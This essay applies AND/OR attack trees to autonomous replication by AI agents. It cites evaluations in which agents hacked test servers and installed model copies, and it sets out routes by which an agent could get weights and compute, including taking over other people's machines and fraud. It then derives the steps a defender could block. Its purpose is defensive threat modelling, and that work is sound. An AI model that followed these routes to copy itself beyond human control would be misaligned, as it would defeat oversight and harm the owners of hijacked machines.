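# Attack trees with AND and OR nodes as a model of how AI agents could replicate

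## Attack trees, fault trees and autonomous replication

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller goals, and keeps dividing them until each step is simple enough for the analyst to judge on its own. *Beyond 2014*, a survey of the field (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019), lists uses on voting schemes, the electricity supply, fraud at cash machines and the radio tags that track goods. The goal at the top can belong to a human or to an AI agent, which is an AI model coupled to software that lets it take actions. Here the goal is autonomous replication, in which the agent sets up working copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. At every node of the tree, the analyst has to decide which abilities the agent could do without, a question that a plain list of abilities leaves open.

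### Opening a safe

The standard teaching example has a burglar in it. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, an article for a programmers' magazine, took opening a physical safe as the goal and laid out the ways to do it. As an outline, his tree looks like this:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe improperly, so that it opens easily later
  - Learn the combination (OR)
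    - Find the combination written down
    - Get the combination from the owner (OR)
      - Threaten the owner
      - Blackmail the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen in on a conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination in it

The word in brackets applies to the lines directly beneath it. Outlines need this label because readers may otherwise be unable to tell whether the indented lines are alternatives or are all required, as in one outline in the textbook *Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2014).

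The goal at the top is the root. The nine lines with nothing beneath them are leaves, the steps that the analyst has decided not to break down further. Picking the lock could be broken down into tools, skill and an undisturbed half hour, but the analyst stops where more detail would no longer help. The root and two of the lines under it are OR nodes, which means that any one child is enough. Eavesdropping is an AND node, which means that every child is needed. The burglar must be listening when the owner says the combination. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) still describes the classic attack tree as having only these two kinds of node.

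An AND node doesn't specify the order of its steps. In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk give an example in which the goal is a free lunch, and one way to get it is to order a meal and leave without paying. The diner must order before leaving, but their formal definition treats an attack as an unordered collection of steps. Wideł and colleagues point out that Schneier's own trees contain steps with an obvious sequence, such as gaining access to a hard drive and reading a file on it. Later authors added a sequential AND node for such cases.

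A minimal attack, or route, is a set of leaves that together reach the root but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. The safe has eight routes. Seven are single leaves, and the eighth combines the two eavesdropping leaves. Bribing the owner and also cutting the safe open would work, but that combines two routes and doesn't count as a ninth. A blocking set is a smallest set of leaves whose prevention stops every route. A leaf that serves more than one branch is called a shared leaf. A diagram with a shared leaf is not strictly a tree, though people still call it one.

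Schneier first used the diagram without numbers. He marked each leaf P for possible or I for impossible and worked upwards. An OR node is possible if at least one child is, and an AND node only if all of them are. In his example, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner, so a defender who trusts the marks has only those two to worry about. The bribe's P passes through three OR nodes on its way to the root, and each needs only one possible child. Eavesdropping is an AND node with two leaves, and it is impossible, so at least one of those leaves must be marked I. Schneier warned that his marks were invented and his tree incomplete. The incompleteness is the harder problem, because a method missing from the tree has no mark to check.

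Prices can replace the letters. In Schneier's version with costs, the cheapest route that needs no special equipment is the bribe, at $20,000. He then supposed that a better salary for the person who knows the combination raises the cost of a successful bribe to $80,000. The cheapest such route now costs $60,000, which is presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten that person instead. The defender has added $60,000 to the cost of one leaf but only $40,000 to the cost of the root, because the burglar can switch to another child of the same OR node. Much of the value of drawing a tree for AI replication is in finding where an agent could switch routes in the same way.

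The node values also depend on who is attacking. Schneier's bored graduate students are unlikely to try bribery or blackmail, while organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison. A tree for an AI agent would need its own node values, which would differ from one model to the next.

### Chance and choice

Attack trees descend from the fault tree, an older diagram used in safety engineering. H. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed it with A. Mearns for the US Air Force, to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman missile (Ericson, 1999). *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) dates the method to 1961, while IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* dates it to 1962. The nuclear industry turned to quantitative risk methods after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and the US nuclear regulator issued a fault tree handbook in 1981.

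Weiss brought tree models into security in 1991 by introducing "threat logic trees" with a diagram of how to gain administrator privileges on a UNIX computer. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces their development from there through Amoroso in 1994 to Salter and colleagues, who in 1998 were the first to use the name "attack tree". Schneier often gets the credit for the name.

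Budde and colleagues conclude that fault trees and attack trees are mathematically equivalent in their basic form. They give the example of a wooden gate. The gate may break because the planks rot, or because the hinges rust, which takes iron hinges, humid air and enough time. An intruder may also breach it by cracking the planks, or by dislodging the hinges, which takes a fragile alloy, a crowbar and enough strength. The fault tree and the attack tree have the same structure, with an OR node over one leaf and an AND node that has three leaves.

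The leaves of a fault tree are events that happen by chance, whereas the leaves of an attack tree are actions that an attacker chooses in order to reach the root. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA's engineers, lists fault-tree events such as hardware failures, human errors and software errors. Schneier's patent on attack trees, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, treats reliability as a special case of security, "with entropy as the attacker", although entropy does not select the easiest route to the root.

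This changes the arithmetic at an OR node. For a fault tree, the analyst wants the chance that at least one child fails, which rises with every additional child that can fail independently. For an attack tree, analysts usually take the value of the best child alone, assuming that the attacker will try only the most promising option. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) describes the same convention. In a small example from Budde and colleagues, the same leaf values give 0.455 at the root of a fault tree and 0.35 at the root of an attack tree. The lower figure suits an attacker who gets one attempt, but an agent that can fail on one branch and then try the next may do better.

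Attack trees suit replication by an AI agent because the agent chooses its steps in pursuit of a goal. Chance still plays a part, since the agent may choose a sensible step but carry it out badly, or a person or service may refuse its request even when it does everything right.

### Replication as the attacker's goal

The definition of the goal that matters most for a tree dates from 2023. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wanted to measure how close the systems of the time were to surviving on their own. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, named the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

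- make money;
- turn money or other resources into additional computing power;
- install copies of its weights and scaffolding on further machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with the file and a suitable machine can run the model, and an open-weight model is one whose developer has published the file for download. Scaffolding, or the harness, is the software that lets a model use tools and act in a loop. In the 2023 experiments, the harness sent the model a description of a goal and the available actions. The model generated text naming its next action, and the harness executed the action, added the outcome to the text and repeated the cycle. Compute is the processing power, and the time on it, that all of this uses. A working copy of an agent needs all three,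 because the model can only produce text, the harness executes the actions named in that text, and both need compute to run.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left stealing the weights from a developer out of the definition, because they wanted a threshold that would still help to bound the risk after a leak or a theft. With an open-weight model, theft is hardly an issue, since the file is already public. Obtaining the weights can therefore be a hard step or no step at all, depending on which model the analyst has in mind.

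Most of the list that Kinniment and colleagues wrote translates easily into a tree. Money, compute and installation are all required, so they become the children of an AND node. Even with money, an agent has nowhere to put a copy until it has compute, and it will ordinarily lose the machines if it cannot pay for them. Each child can have OR nodes beneath it, because each can come about in more than one way. For making money, the definition gives one lawful and one criminal example. The definition also includes the phrase "money or other resources", so money might be replaceable, and the analyst has to decide whether it is when drawing the tree.

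Few attack trees have an AND node at the root. Shostack expects most to be OR trees and advises readers to draw them that way. His example, getting into a building, consists entirely of alternatives, and a defender has to close every one. With an AND node at the root, the defender needs to stop only one branch, but that still means closing every alternative inside it.

The ability to recognise a failing strategy and adopt another does not fit naturally among these nodes. It lets the agent move from one child of an OR node to another after the first fails, but is not itself a step towards the root, as completing an installation might be. An agent without this ability would try one child at each OR node and get stuck if that child failed, however many alternatives the tree contained. Adding the ability as a leaf would count it in only one place, although it affects how useful every OR node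 is to the agent.

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, chosen to be easier than replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, but consistently failed to overcome the difficulties that arose in complex tasks. The researchers judged the agents far from capable of autonomous replication. That judgement is now out of date because it concerned models from early 2023, and even then the researchers warned that their tests could not rule out the ability in the next generation.

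The experiments deliberately tested only whether models were able to do the tasks, regardless of whether they were inclined to, so when a model refused a task, a human overseer edited the refusal to let the run continue. An attack tree has the same scope, since the analyst takes the goal as given and leaves aside whether the agent would ever pursue it. For an agent that does, the tree should help the analyst work out which steps the agent can substitute when another is blocked, what each route costs, and how likely an attempt is to succeed.

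## Setting the goal and drawing the tree

"Replication" can mean several goals, and an analyst who starts breaking it into steps before choosing a goal will mix steps from all of them. The analyst therefore first sets the goal at the root and the agent's starting position, then fills in the steps between them.

### Fixing the root

The smallest goal is one working copy. A larger goal is a chain in which each copy sets up the next. The largest is a population that replaces the copies it loses and so lasts indefinitely.

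The choice of goal determines which steps the agent needs. To make a single copy, it needs weights, compute and a working installation. The goal is reached once the copy runs, so the agent doesn't have to replace lost machines. For a chain, the installation must also include a harness and instructions, because the copy has to repeat the whole process itself. For a self-sustaining population, new copies must also appear at least as fast as old ones disappear, but a tree whose steps either succeed or fail cannot represent this rate.

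Experimenters have to make the same choice before they can count successes. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to break into deliberately vulnerable servers on a test network and set up a copy of a model there. They counted a run as a success once the copy answered requests. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse the task. In another set of runs, the agent also had to launch its copy against the next server, and it succeeded in 2 of 32. The instructions differed between the two sets and the counts are small, so the results give only a rough idea of how much harder the second goal is.

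*On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* (Mantel and Probst, 2019) distinguishes goals that the attacker has to reach at some moment from goals that must hold from some moment onwards. A bank robber who wants to own a large sum has succeeded even if the money is gone a year later, while someone who steals a system's master key may want to go on knowing it after the key changes. Mantel and Probst also allow for goals that must hold for a certain length of time, which suit replication best.

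In the running example, the root goal is that at least one working copy of the agent stays in operation, outside anyone's control, for three months. The three-month figure is invented, but the goal must specify some period because otherwise nobody can say whether the agent needs to replace its machines.

### Where the agent starts

A tree also depends on what the agent already has. The running example assumes that the agent runs on its developer's machines and that no copy of its weights exists anywhere else. The agent can reach the internet, but it has no money and no machines of its own.

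Other starting points make the tree smaller. If someone has leaked the weights, the agent starts with them, so the analyst deletes that child of the root and keeps the rest. The effect is larger under an OR node, because one child that already holds satisfies the whole node, and the analyst deletes the node and everything beneath it. An agent whose user has given it a payment card may likewise start with the money step already done.

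### Splitting the goal

The first split divides the root into weights, compute, deployment and upkeep. It resembles the division in RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, which Air and colleagues summarise as obtaining resources, getting weights out, deploying onto compute and persisting. Splitting again gives the complete running example:

- A working copy stays in operation for three months (AND)
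  - Weights: the agent has weights to run (OR)
    - **w1**: copies its own weights out
    - **w2**: uses openly published weights
  - Compute: the agent has machines (OR)
    - It has rented machines (AND)
      - **m**: obtains money
      - **r**: rents machines
    - **t**: takes over machines it does not own
  - **d**: deploys a working copy
  - Upkeep: the agent makes good its losses (OR)
    - It replaces machines with money (AND)
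      - **m**: obtains money (the same leaf as above)
      - **k1**: pays to replace lost machines
    - It replaces machines by takeover (AND)
      - **t**: takes over machines it does not own (the same leaf as above)
      - **k2**: replaces lost machines by taking over more

Logicians would write the same tree as a formula, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

root = (w1 ∨ w2) ∧ ((m ∧ r) ∨ t) ∧ d ∧ ((m ∧ k1) ∨ (t ∧ k2))

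The formula has ten places for leaves but only eight different ones, because the shared leaves m and t each appear twice. An agent that has found a source of money can use it to rent its first machines and later to replace them, and an agent that has learned to take over machines can do so again. A proper drawing has one m and one t, each with two lines leading down to it.

In the running example, m stands for a source of money that lasts the full three months, so it either succeeds in both places or fails in both. Two separate leaves would also allow for an agent that obtains money for renting but not for replacements. That can happen, and an analyst who expects it should draw two leaves with different names.

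### Testing each gate

For every child of an AND node, the analyst asks whether the agent could reach the goal without it. If it could, the child belongs under an OR node or nowhere. For every child of an OR node, the analyst asks whether it would be enough by itself. Renting machines (r) is not enough, since somebody has to pay for them, so r sits with m under an AND node instead of standing alone as an alternative to t.

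Published lists of what replication requires sometimes include steps that aren't necessary in general. Kinniment and colleagues include making money, while Air and colleagues leave it out and write that an agent must hack a target. Each list suited the experiments it was written for, but an agent can get compute without money by taking over machines, or without hacking by renting them. The running tree therefore puts making money and hacking a target under an OR node.

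Some answers depend on an assumption, which the analyst should write beside the node. A copy could last three months without any upkeep, for instance, if nobody noticed it and no machine failed. The running example assumes that the agent will lose at least one machine it depends on during that time, so upkeep stays under the root.

The AND node above m and r also assumes that renting requires money. Some companies offer small amounts of hosting for free, and *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post about agents that consist mostly of text files, suggests that such offers would be enough for agents of that kind. The running example keeps the assumption because a large model requires far more powerful machines.

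A last check is whether every child of the AND node could succeed and the goal still fail. This could happen if the agent had weights and machines but no harness. Air and colleagues therefore divide copying into the weights, the harness and the instructions. In the running tree, d covers installing all three and getting them to work together.

### Where to stop splitting

A leaf is small enough when somebody can measure it or defend against it.

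To measure a step, an analyst needs a written task with a fixed starting point and a standard for success. One of the twelve tasks that Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents in 2023 was close to d: install a named open-weight model on a rented server and confirm that it could generate text. The researchers supplied the hosting account, so the result doesn't measure m or r. A leaf should include only the work that the test leaves to the agent, or the analyst will credit the agent with steps that someone else did.

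Another reason to divide a step is that different people may be able to stop different parts of it. A hosting company can turn a customer away, which affects r, while only the owners of badly protected machines can do much about t. If one leaf combined the two, a defence against either would seem to cover both. By this standard m is too coarse, because money can come from lawful work or from fraud, and different people would have to stop each. A working analyst would probably put an OR node there, but the running example keeps m as a single leaf so that the tree stays small. Hardly anyone can defend against w2 once a model is public, because people who have downloaded the file can pass it on.

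### Whether w2 counts as a copy

An open-weight agent has no difficulty with w2, because it can download its own model from a public site and get the same file it would have got by copying.

For a closed model, w2 means installing some other model. Air and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 this way because it had no access to its own weights. It set up a working installation of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse. This isn't replication under Kinniment and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to install its own weights. The new installation keeps the instructions and the harness but runs them with a weaker model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, using a different harness, succeeded in only 19% of its own runs on the same target. If Claude began a chain this way, every link after the first would depend on what Qwen can do, and the analyst would need new leaf values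 for those links.

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes a case in which no weights move. OpenClaw is an open-source harness for agents, and everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another fits in about 50 kilobytes of text. Such an agent can copy its text to a new server, start the harness there and keep using a model hosted by a company. If that counts as replication, the weights node fails its gate test, and the analyst would have to rename it "access to a model" and add the hosted model as a third alternative. The company could refuse to serve the copy, though the post's author expects such agents to switch between providers and, in future, to open models.

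The root of the running example defines a copy as the agent's harness and instructions running on weights that no company can withdraw, so w2 counts as a success and hosted models do not. Other analysts may reasonably define a copy differently. Someone who thinks that only the same weights make the same agent would delete w2, and every route would then have to include w1. A practical reason to keep w2 is that a defender has to deal with whatever the agent has installed, even if it is a different model. However, a closed model may be dangerous because of abilities that its open substitute lacks, which is a reason to delete w2.

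### Putting steps in order

Some steps in the running example must happen in order, since an agent can't deploy a copy before it has a machine to put it on. An ordered AND node, which many papers call SAND for "sequential AND", requires all its children to succeed in order from left to right.

Mantel and Probst illustrate the difference with thefts from a cash machine. A thief who wants a customer's card and PIN can get them in either order, so an ordinary AND node fits. A thief who wants to copy the card with a hidden reader has to install the reader first, so the AND node must be ordered. Their formal definition treats an attack as a sequence of actions. An ordinary AND node allows its children's actions to be interleaved in any way, while an ordered node requires each child to finish before the next one starts.

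In the running example, the leaves w2, t, d and k2 together are enough to reach the root. With no required order, four leaves allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 sequences. If weights and compute must come before deployment, and deployment before replacement, only two sequences remain, because only w2 and t can swap places.

To build this in, the analyst would make the root an ordered AND node with three children: an ordinary AND node over weights and compute, then d, then upkeep. But under Mantel and Probst's definition, a shared leaf adds an action everywhere it appears, so the sequence for an agent that rents and pays would contain m twice, before renting and again after deployment. The tree would then describe an agent that has to find money a second time, which contradicts the decision to treat m as one lasting source.

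The running example therefore keeps its ordinary AND nodes. The order of the steps doesn't affect whether the agent can reach the goal, or the total cost of the steps. It does affect how long an attempt takes, and it matters to a defender who wants to know which steps come early enough to warn of the others.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) includes a tree of one agent's attack on one machine. The tree shows the phases in order and the competing hypotheses within each phase, with colours marking those that worked, failed or went untried. The researchers reconstructed it from the agent's log, so it contains only options that this agent thought of. In an attack tree, the analyst also has to include options that no agent has tried yet.

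### Common errors in drawing

Analysts often mark a habitual step as a necessary one. Air and colleagues tracked their runs against eight milestones, one of which was logging in to the target with credentials taken from it. When Qwen attacked the second server in a chain, it logged in this way in 79% of runs but gained full control of the server in 94%. At least 15% of runs therefore gained control without the login, because the server's weakness gave the agent a more direct way in. Another milestone was copying the weights from the original machine, but some agents fetched the public file instead. A defender who read the milestones as children of an AND node might guard the login and wrongly think the server safe.

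The opposite mistake is to draw steps as alternatives when both rely on something that the tree leaves out. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) gives an example from AI safety. Developers might build safe goals into an AI before it starts to improve itself, or they might steer its goals while it improves. The second option may depend on part of the first, because steering may only work on an AI whose developers built it to accept steering.

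In the running example, the omitted prerequisite is internet access, which the agent needs to fetch published weights, rent machines or take machines over. The tree can leave it out only because the starting position includes it. For an agent without a connection, the analyst would add access as a fifth child of the root. Otherwise, the tree would hide the one step whose prevention stops all the others, and the branches would look independent.

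Labels also cause errors. *An ontological lens on attack trees* examines a published tree with the root "SCADA Compromised" (SCADA is a kind of industrial control system). Some of its labels, such as "Database" and "Workstation", name objects. "Unavailable Network" seems to name a state, and "Incorrect monitoring" a type of event. One of the tree's minimal attacks is the single leaf "Database", and a reader can't tell from it what the attacker is supposed to do. Adding a number such as a price doesn't help, because the reader wouldn't know which action it applied to.

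The same paper hypothesizes that two people who separately draw a tree for the same scenario will produce completely different trees. It does not test this, but it gives a plausible reason: the formalism provides almost no guidance on how to split a goal, and defines each node only with a free-text label.

Much of the confusion goes away if the inner nodes of a finished tree are goals and the leaves are the attacker's actions, as they are for Mantel and Probst. While the analyst is still working, a leaf may be a goal, which is a sign that it needs splitting. In the running example, every leaf therefore begins with a verb whose subject is the agent, and the nodes above describe what the agent has as a result.

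Facts about the world need separate treatment because the agent does not bring them about. For example, w2 is worthwhile only if somebody has published a good enough model. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that generates attack trees automatically and tags every node as a fact, an action, a detection or a gate. An analyst working by hand can do the same, or list the facts beside the tree with the other assumptions.

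### What others have drawn

Barrett and Baum built a fault tree for a much larger event than replication. Its top event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions must all hold:

- an AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself;
- people build a "seed AI" that is able to start doing so;
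- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Further AND and OR nodes sit beneath these. For example, one way to build a seed AI is to emulate a human brain, which requires scanning, translation into digital form and simulation. Several OR nodes also have a child labelled "other" to show that the list of alternatives may be incomplete.

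The tree contains no probabilities. Barrett and Baum considered many of the quantities highly uncertain, and thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research than one paper allowed. They regarded adding numbers as an important next step, but argued that the structure alone could show where the main uncertainties lie and which interventions might help. That seems right if the gates are correct.

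The paper describes one gate inconsistently. It first has containment failing if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. Under the gate test, "and" fits better, because if the limits hold, there is no superintelligence to contain.

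Barrett and Baum drew a gate marked "AND/OR?" where they were unsure of the logic itself. They had listed four types of safety measure that developers might build into an AI, and did not know whether one would be enough or all four were necessary. They proposed working through each combination of gates, perhaps with a probability for each. In the running example, an analyst who doubts that renting always takes money can likewise draw the tree with m and without it, and see whether the conclusion changes.

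*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, a 2026 post by a cybersecurity practitioner, is much closer to the subject. Its end point is an AI agent replicating itself on compute that nobody monitors. The post adapts the format of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and sorts 25 techniques under six tactics: discovery, defence evasion, resource acquisition, exfiltration, replication and persistence. The tactics are in rough order, though the author notes that they can overlap or run at the same time.

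A matrix has no gates, so it doesn't show which steps are alternatives. Obtaining funds and hijacking other people's machines both appear under resource acquisition, but the layout doesn't show that an agent might manage with only one of them. A defender could make it much harder for agents to obtain money, see that entry in the matrix improve, and not realise that agents can hijack machines instead. The author does make one logical claim in the text, that a closed model has to get its weights out before it can replicate. Adding that claim to the running tree means deleting w2, which lets a reader see what the claim assumes and disagree with it.

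The matrix also has advantages over a tree. It rates what current agents can do with each technique, and gives the evidence for the rating and possible defences. The author can add a technique without deciding how it combines with the other 24. Four of the entries are the author's own proposals, with no evidence yet that any agent can carry them out, and a tree would need a definite place for each. The matrix also handles evasion better. Hiding from a monitor may help an agent with nearly every step in the running tree, but it isn't necessary where nobody is watching, so it doesn't fit well as a child of the root. An analyst could collect candidate steps from the matrix and then test them as gates, but would first have to fix a starting position, because the author deliberately leaves it open and treats each technique as conditional on whatever access it needs.

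The only published attack tree that appears to have both AND and OR nodes, and unauthorised replication by an AI agent at its root, is in *Attack Tree Generator*, part of one individual's open-source software package. Each node has a cost, a difficulty and a likelihood. The program adds up the costs at an AND node, takes the lowest at an OR node and prints the cheapest paths in dollars. Its documentation gives no source for any of the values, so the totals are not evidence of what replication would cost. The root covers only getting round the rules that limit copying inside the package's own controlled environment, which leaves out most of what an agent would need to replicate outside it.

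Other recent work is related but does not model agent replication as a tree with both AND and OR nodes. *MATRA* (2026) has attack trees for a system built on OpenClaw, but the agent is the target. Each harmful outcome splits into two objectives that must both succeed, such as manipulating the agent and getting data out through it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes scenarios in which AI systems copy themselves out, but it uses a different safety-engineering method, which looks for failures in the way one part of a system controls another. Air and colleagues draw a small diagram of self-replication that splits the capability into hacking and copying, and copying into its three parts. The diagram has no alternatives, so it cannot show an agent replacing one step with another.

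## Finding substitution routes and the steps that block them all

From a tree's AND and OR nodes alone, an analyst can list every route to the root and every smallest set of steps whose prevention would block all the routes. Neither list requires prices or probabilities. For the running tree, both lists are short enough to work out by hand, though the two shared leaves make them hard to guess. The counts from that tree illustrate the method and do not measure how many routes a real agent would have.

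### The structure function

The analyst first needs a rule for deciding whether a given set of leaves is enough. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, use a structure function, which starts from the set A of leaves that the attacker completes and gives every node the value 1 (reached) or 0 (not reached):

- a leaf has the value 1 if it belongs to A;
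- an OR node has the value 1 if at least one of its children does;
- an AND node has the value 1 if all of its children do.

Let f(A) be the value at the root. In the running tree, f({w2, t, d, k2}) = 1. The agent gets weights from w2 and machines from t, completes d, and gets upkeep from t and k2 together. Without k2, the upkeep node drops to 0, and so does the root.

Eight leaves can form 2⁸ = 256 different sets, counting the empty one. In the running example, 36 of these sets reach the root, but 30 of them include at least one step that the agent could have skipped. The other six are the minimal attacks, or routes.

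The six routes are enough to describe all 36 sets, because adding a leaf to a successful set never makes it fail. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call this property coherence, and every tree built only from AND and OR nodes has it. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in their survey *Fault Tree Analysis*, warn that a tree without coherence often contains a modelling error. This makes sense for machinery, where a second broken part rarely repairs the first. Coherence is a less safe assumption for an agent that needs to stay unnoticed. If it rents machines quietly and also takes over other people's, it may attract attention and lose both. The running tree stays coherent by counting a step as successful only if it doesn't spoil the others.

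### Expanding the tree into routes

Nobody needs to test all 256 sets. The analyst can work upwards from the leaves with three operations:

1. At an OR node, put the children's lists of minimal attacks together into one list.
2. At an AND node, take one minimal attack from each child and merge them, in every possible combination.
3. Delete any set that contains another set on the list.

Mauw and Oostdijk's free-lunch tree has a simple case of merging. A diner orders, then leaves either through the bathroom window or by just running. Combining the order with each way of leaving gives two attacks that share their first step. Expanding the whole tree this way gives six attacks.

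In the running tree, compute has the minimal attacks {m, r} and {t}, and upkeep has {m, k1} and {t, k2}. Both nodes are children of the root's AND node, so the analyst merges them in pairs:

| | Upkeep by {m, k1} | Upkeep by {t, k2} |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute by {m, r}** | {m, r, k1} | {m, r, t, k2} |
| **Compute by {t}** | {t, m, k1} | {t, k2} |

The set {m, r, t, k2} describes an agent that rents its first machines and replaces them by takeover. The analyst deletes this set because it contains {t, k2}, which is already enough for the agent to succeed. An agent that can take over machines does not need to find money and rent some. The other mixed set, {t, m, k1}, stays. Without t the agent would have no machines, since r is missing, and if it lacked either m or k1 it could not replace them.

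Three combinations remain. Each needs d and one of the two sources of weights, which makes six routes:

- {w1, m, r, k1, d} and {w2, m, r, k1, d}, in which the agent rents machines and pays to replace them;
- {w1, t, k2, d} and {w2, t, k2, d}, in which it takes over machines, replaces them the same way and never needs money;
- {w1, t, m, k1, d} and {w2, t, m, k1, d}, in which it starts on machines it has taken over and pays for replacements.

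The deletion depends on drawing t as a shared leaf. If t were split into one leaf for taking over the first machines and another for being able to do so later, renting first and taking over afterwards would be a separate route. If m were also split this way, the tree would have eight routes. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that a tree without shared leaves never produces a set that needs deleting.

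Merging can also produce two copies of the same leaf, as it does with m when we merge {m, r} and {m, k1}. Mauw and Oostdijk would keep both copies. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an attacker who must open three doors with the same key. An analyst can treat the three doors as one when checking only whether the attack is possible, but not when working out how long it takes. The running tree keeps one copy of m, because m stands for a single source of money that lasts three months.

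Larger trees need software. PTC's *MOCUS*, a page of documentation for a fault-tree program, describes a procedure that works down from the root. The program replaces an OR node with a separate list for each child, adds an AND node's children to the existing list, and then removes any list that is a superset of another. Working upwards usually takes more computation, according to Ruijters and Stoelinga, but it yields the minimal attacks for every node, as it did here for compute and upkeep.

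The number of routes can grow very quickly. An AND node over ten OR nodes, each with three separate leaves, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that when a diagram has shared leaves, finding even one successful attack with the fewest steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

Fault-tree analysts often avoid the problem by looking only for cut sets with few events, since many parts are unlikely to fail together by chance. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe sorting cut sets by the number of events in them. Leaving out the longer cut sets is risky in an attack tree, because it could remove the route an agent would choose. An agent carries out the steps deliberately, so it may have a better chance with five easy steps than with four hard ones.

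### Turning the question round for the defender

A defender wants to know which steps to prevent to block every route. For fault trees, the lecture notes *CutSets for ETA and FTA* define a path set as a set of events such that the top event cannot happen if none of them occurs. A path set is minimal if removing any member makes this no longer true. Here, "blocking set" means a minimal path set. "Smallest" therefore means that no member can be removed, and one blocking set may still have more leaves than another.

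The analyst can find blocking sets with the same three operations. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the recipe: turn every AND node into an OR node, every OR node into an AND node, and every leaf into its opposite. The swap works because a defender stops an AND node by stopping any one child, but has to stop every child of an OR node. With each letter now standing for the *prevention* of that step, the running tree becomes:

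blocked = (w1 ∧ w2) ∨ ((m ∨ r) ∧ t) ∨ d ∨ ((m ∨ k1) ∧ (t ∨ k2))

The weights branch gives {w1, w2}, and deployment gives {d}. Compute gives {m, t} and {r, t}. Upkeep gives {m, t}, {m, k2}, {k1, t} and {k1, k2}, the first of which is already on the list. Because the root is now an OR node, the analyst merges the lists, which gives seven blocking sets.

| Blocking set (illustration) | What the agent cannot get | Could a first copy still run? |
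|---|---|---|
| {d} | a working installation | No |
| {w1, w2} | weights | No |
| {m, t} | machines or upkeep | No |
| {r, t} | machines | No |
| {m, k2} | upkeep | Yes, on machines it has taken over |
| {k1, t} | upkeep | Yes, on rented machines |
| {k1, k2} | upkeep | Yes, on either |

The last column matters because the root goal is three months of operation. The three blocking sets that close only upkeep let a copy start, and they work only if it then loses a machine it can't replace. If the agent could last three months without losing a machine, those three sets wouldn't stop it, but the other four would. A defender worried about what a copy could do in its first week would also want one of those four.

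Finding the blocking sets is easier than calculating their cost. Mauw and Oostdijk consider taking the cost of the cheapest step to prevent in each route and adding these costs up. They use this sum as an example of a quantity that an analyst can't correctly calculate node by node. Even when calculated from the finished list of routes, the sum can count the same work more than once. If d were the cheapest step to prevent in every route of the running tree, the sum would count its cost six times.

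### Steps with and without substitutes

Four of the six routes need money, so it is a natural target for a defender, but m is not a blocking set by itself. An agent with no money can still follow {w1, t, k2, d} or {w2, t, k2, d}, taking over its first machines and then more of them as it loses some. Denying money alone makes an agent that planned to use it switch to one of these routes, and has no effect on an agent that already planned to take over machines. To block all six routes, the defender also has to prevent t or k2.

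Preventing some pairs of steps leaves routes open even though it seems to block them all. For example, if a defender prevents r and k2, the agent can't rent machines or replace any by takeover, but the mixed routes remain open because it can take over its first machines and pay for the replacements. This gap is easy to miss when different people guard the two branches, since each would see their half of the problem solved.

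Deployment is the only leaf in the running tree without a substitute, so it appears in every route and {d} is the only blocking set with one member. Defenders still should not devote all their effort to preventing deployment, because it takes place on whatever machines the agent has obtained, some rented and some taken over, and no single defender is in charge of all of them. Blocking a single leaf can therefore require many separate defences.

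The leaf d may also lack a substitute only because the analyst stopped splitting there, so the routes and blocking sets can change even when the agent doesn't. If the analyst splits d into two alternative ways of getting a copy to work, the number of routes doubles from six to twelve, and a blocking set with two members replaces {d}. If the analyst instead splits d into three necessary parts (weights, harness and instructions), there are still six routes, but each part is a blocking set by itself.

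Fault-tree engineers draw a diamond around an event they have left undeveloped, either because they lack information or because they think it unimportant. In the running tree, a diamond around d would mark its special position as provisional. Leaf m should have one too. If the analyst splits it into lawful work and fraud, {m, t} becomes a set of three, and a defence that seemed to need two successes needs three.

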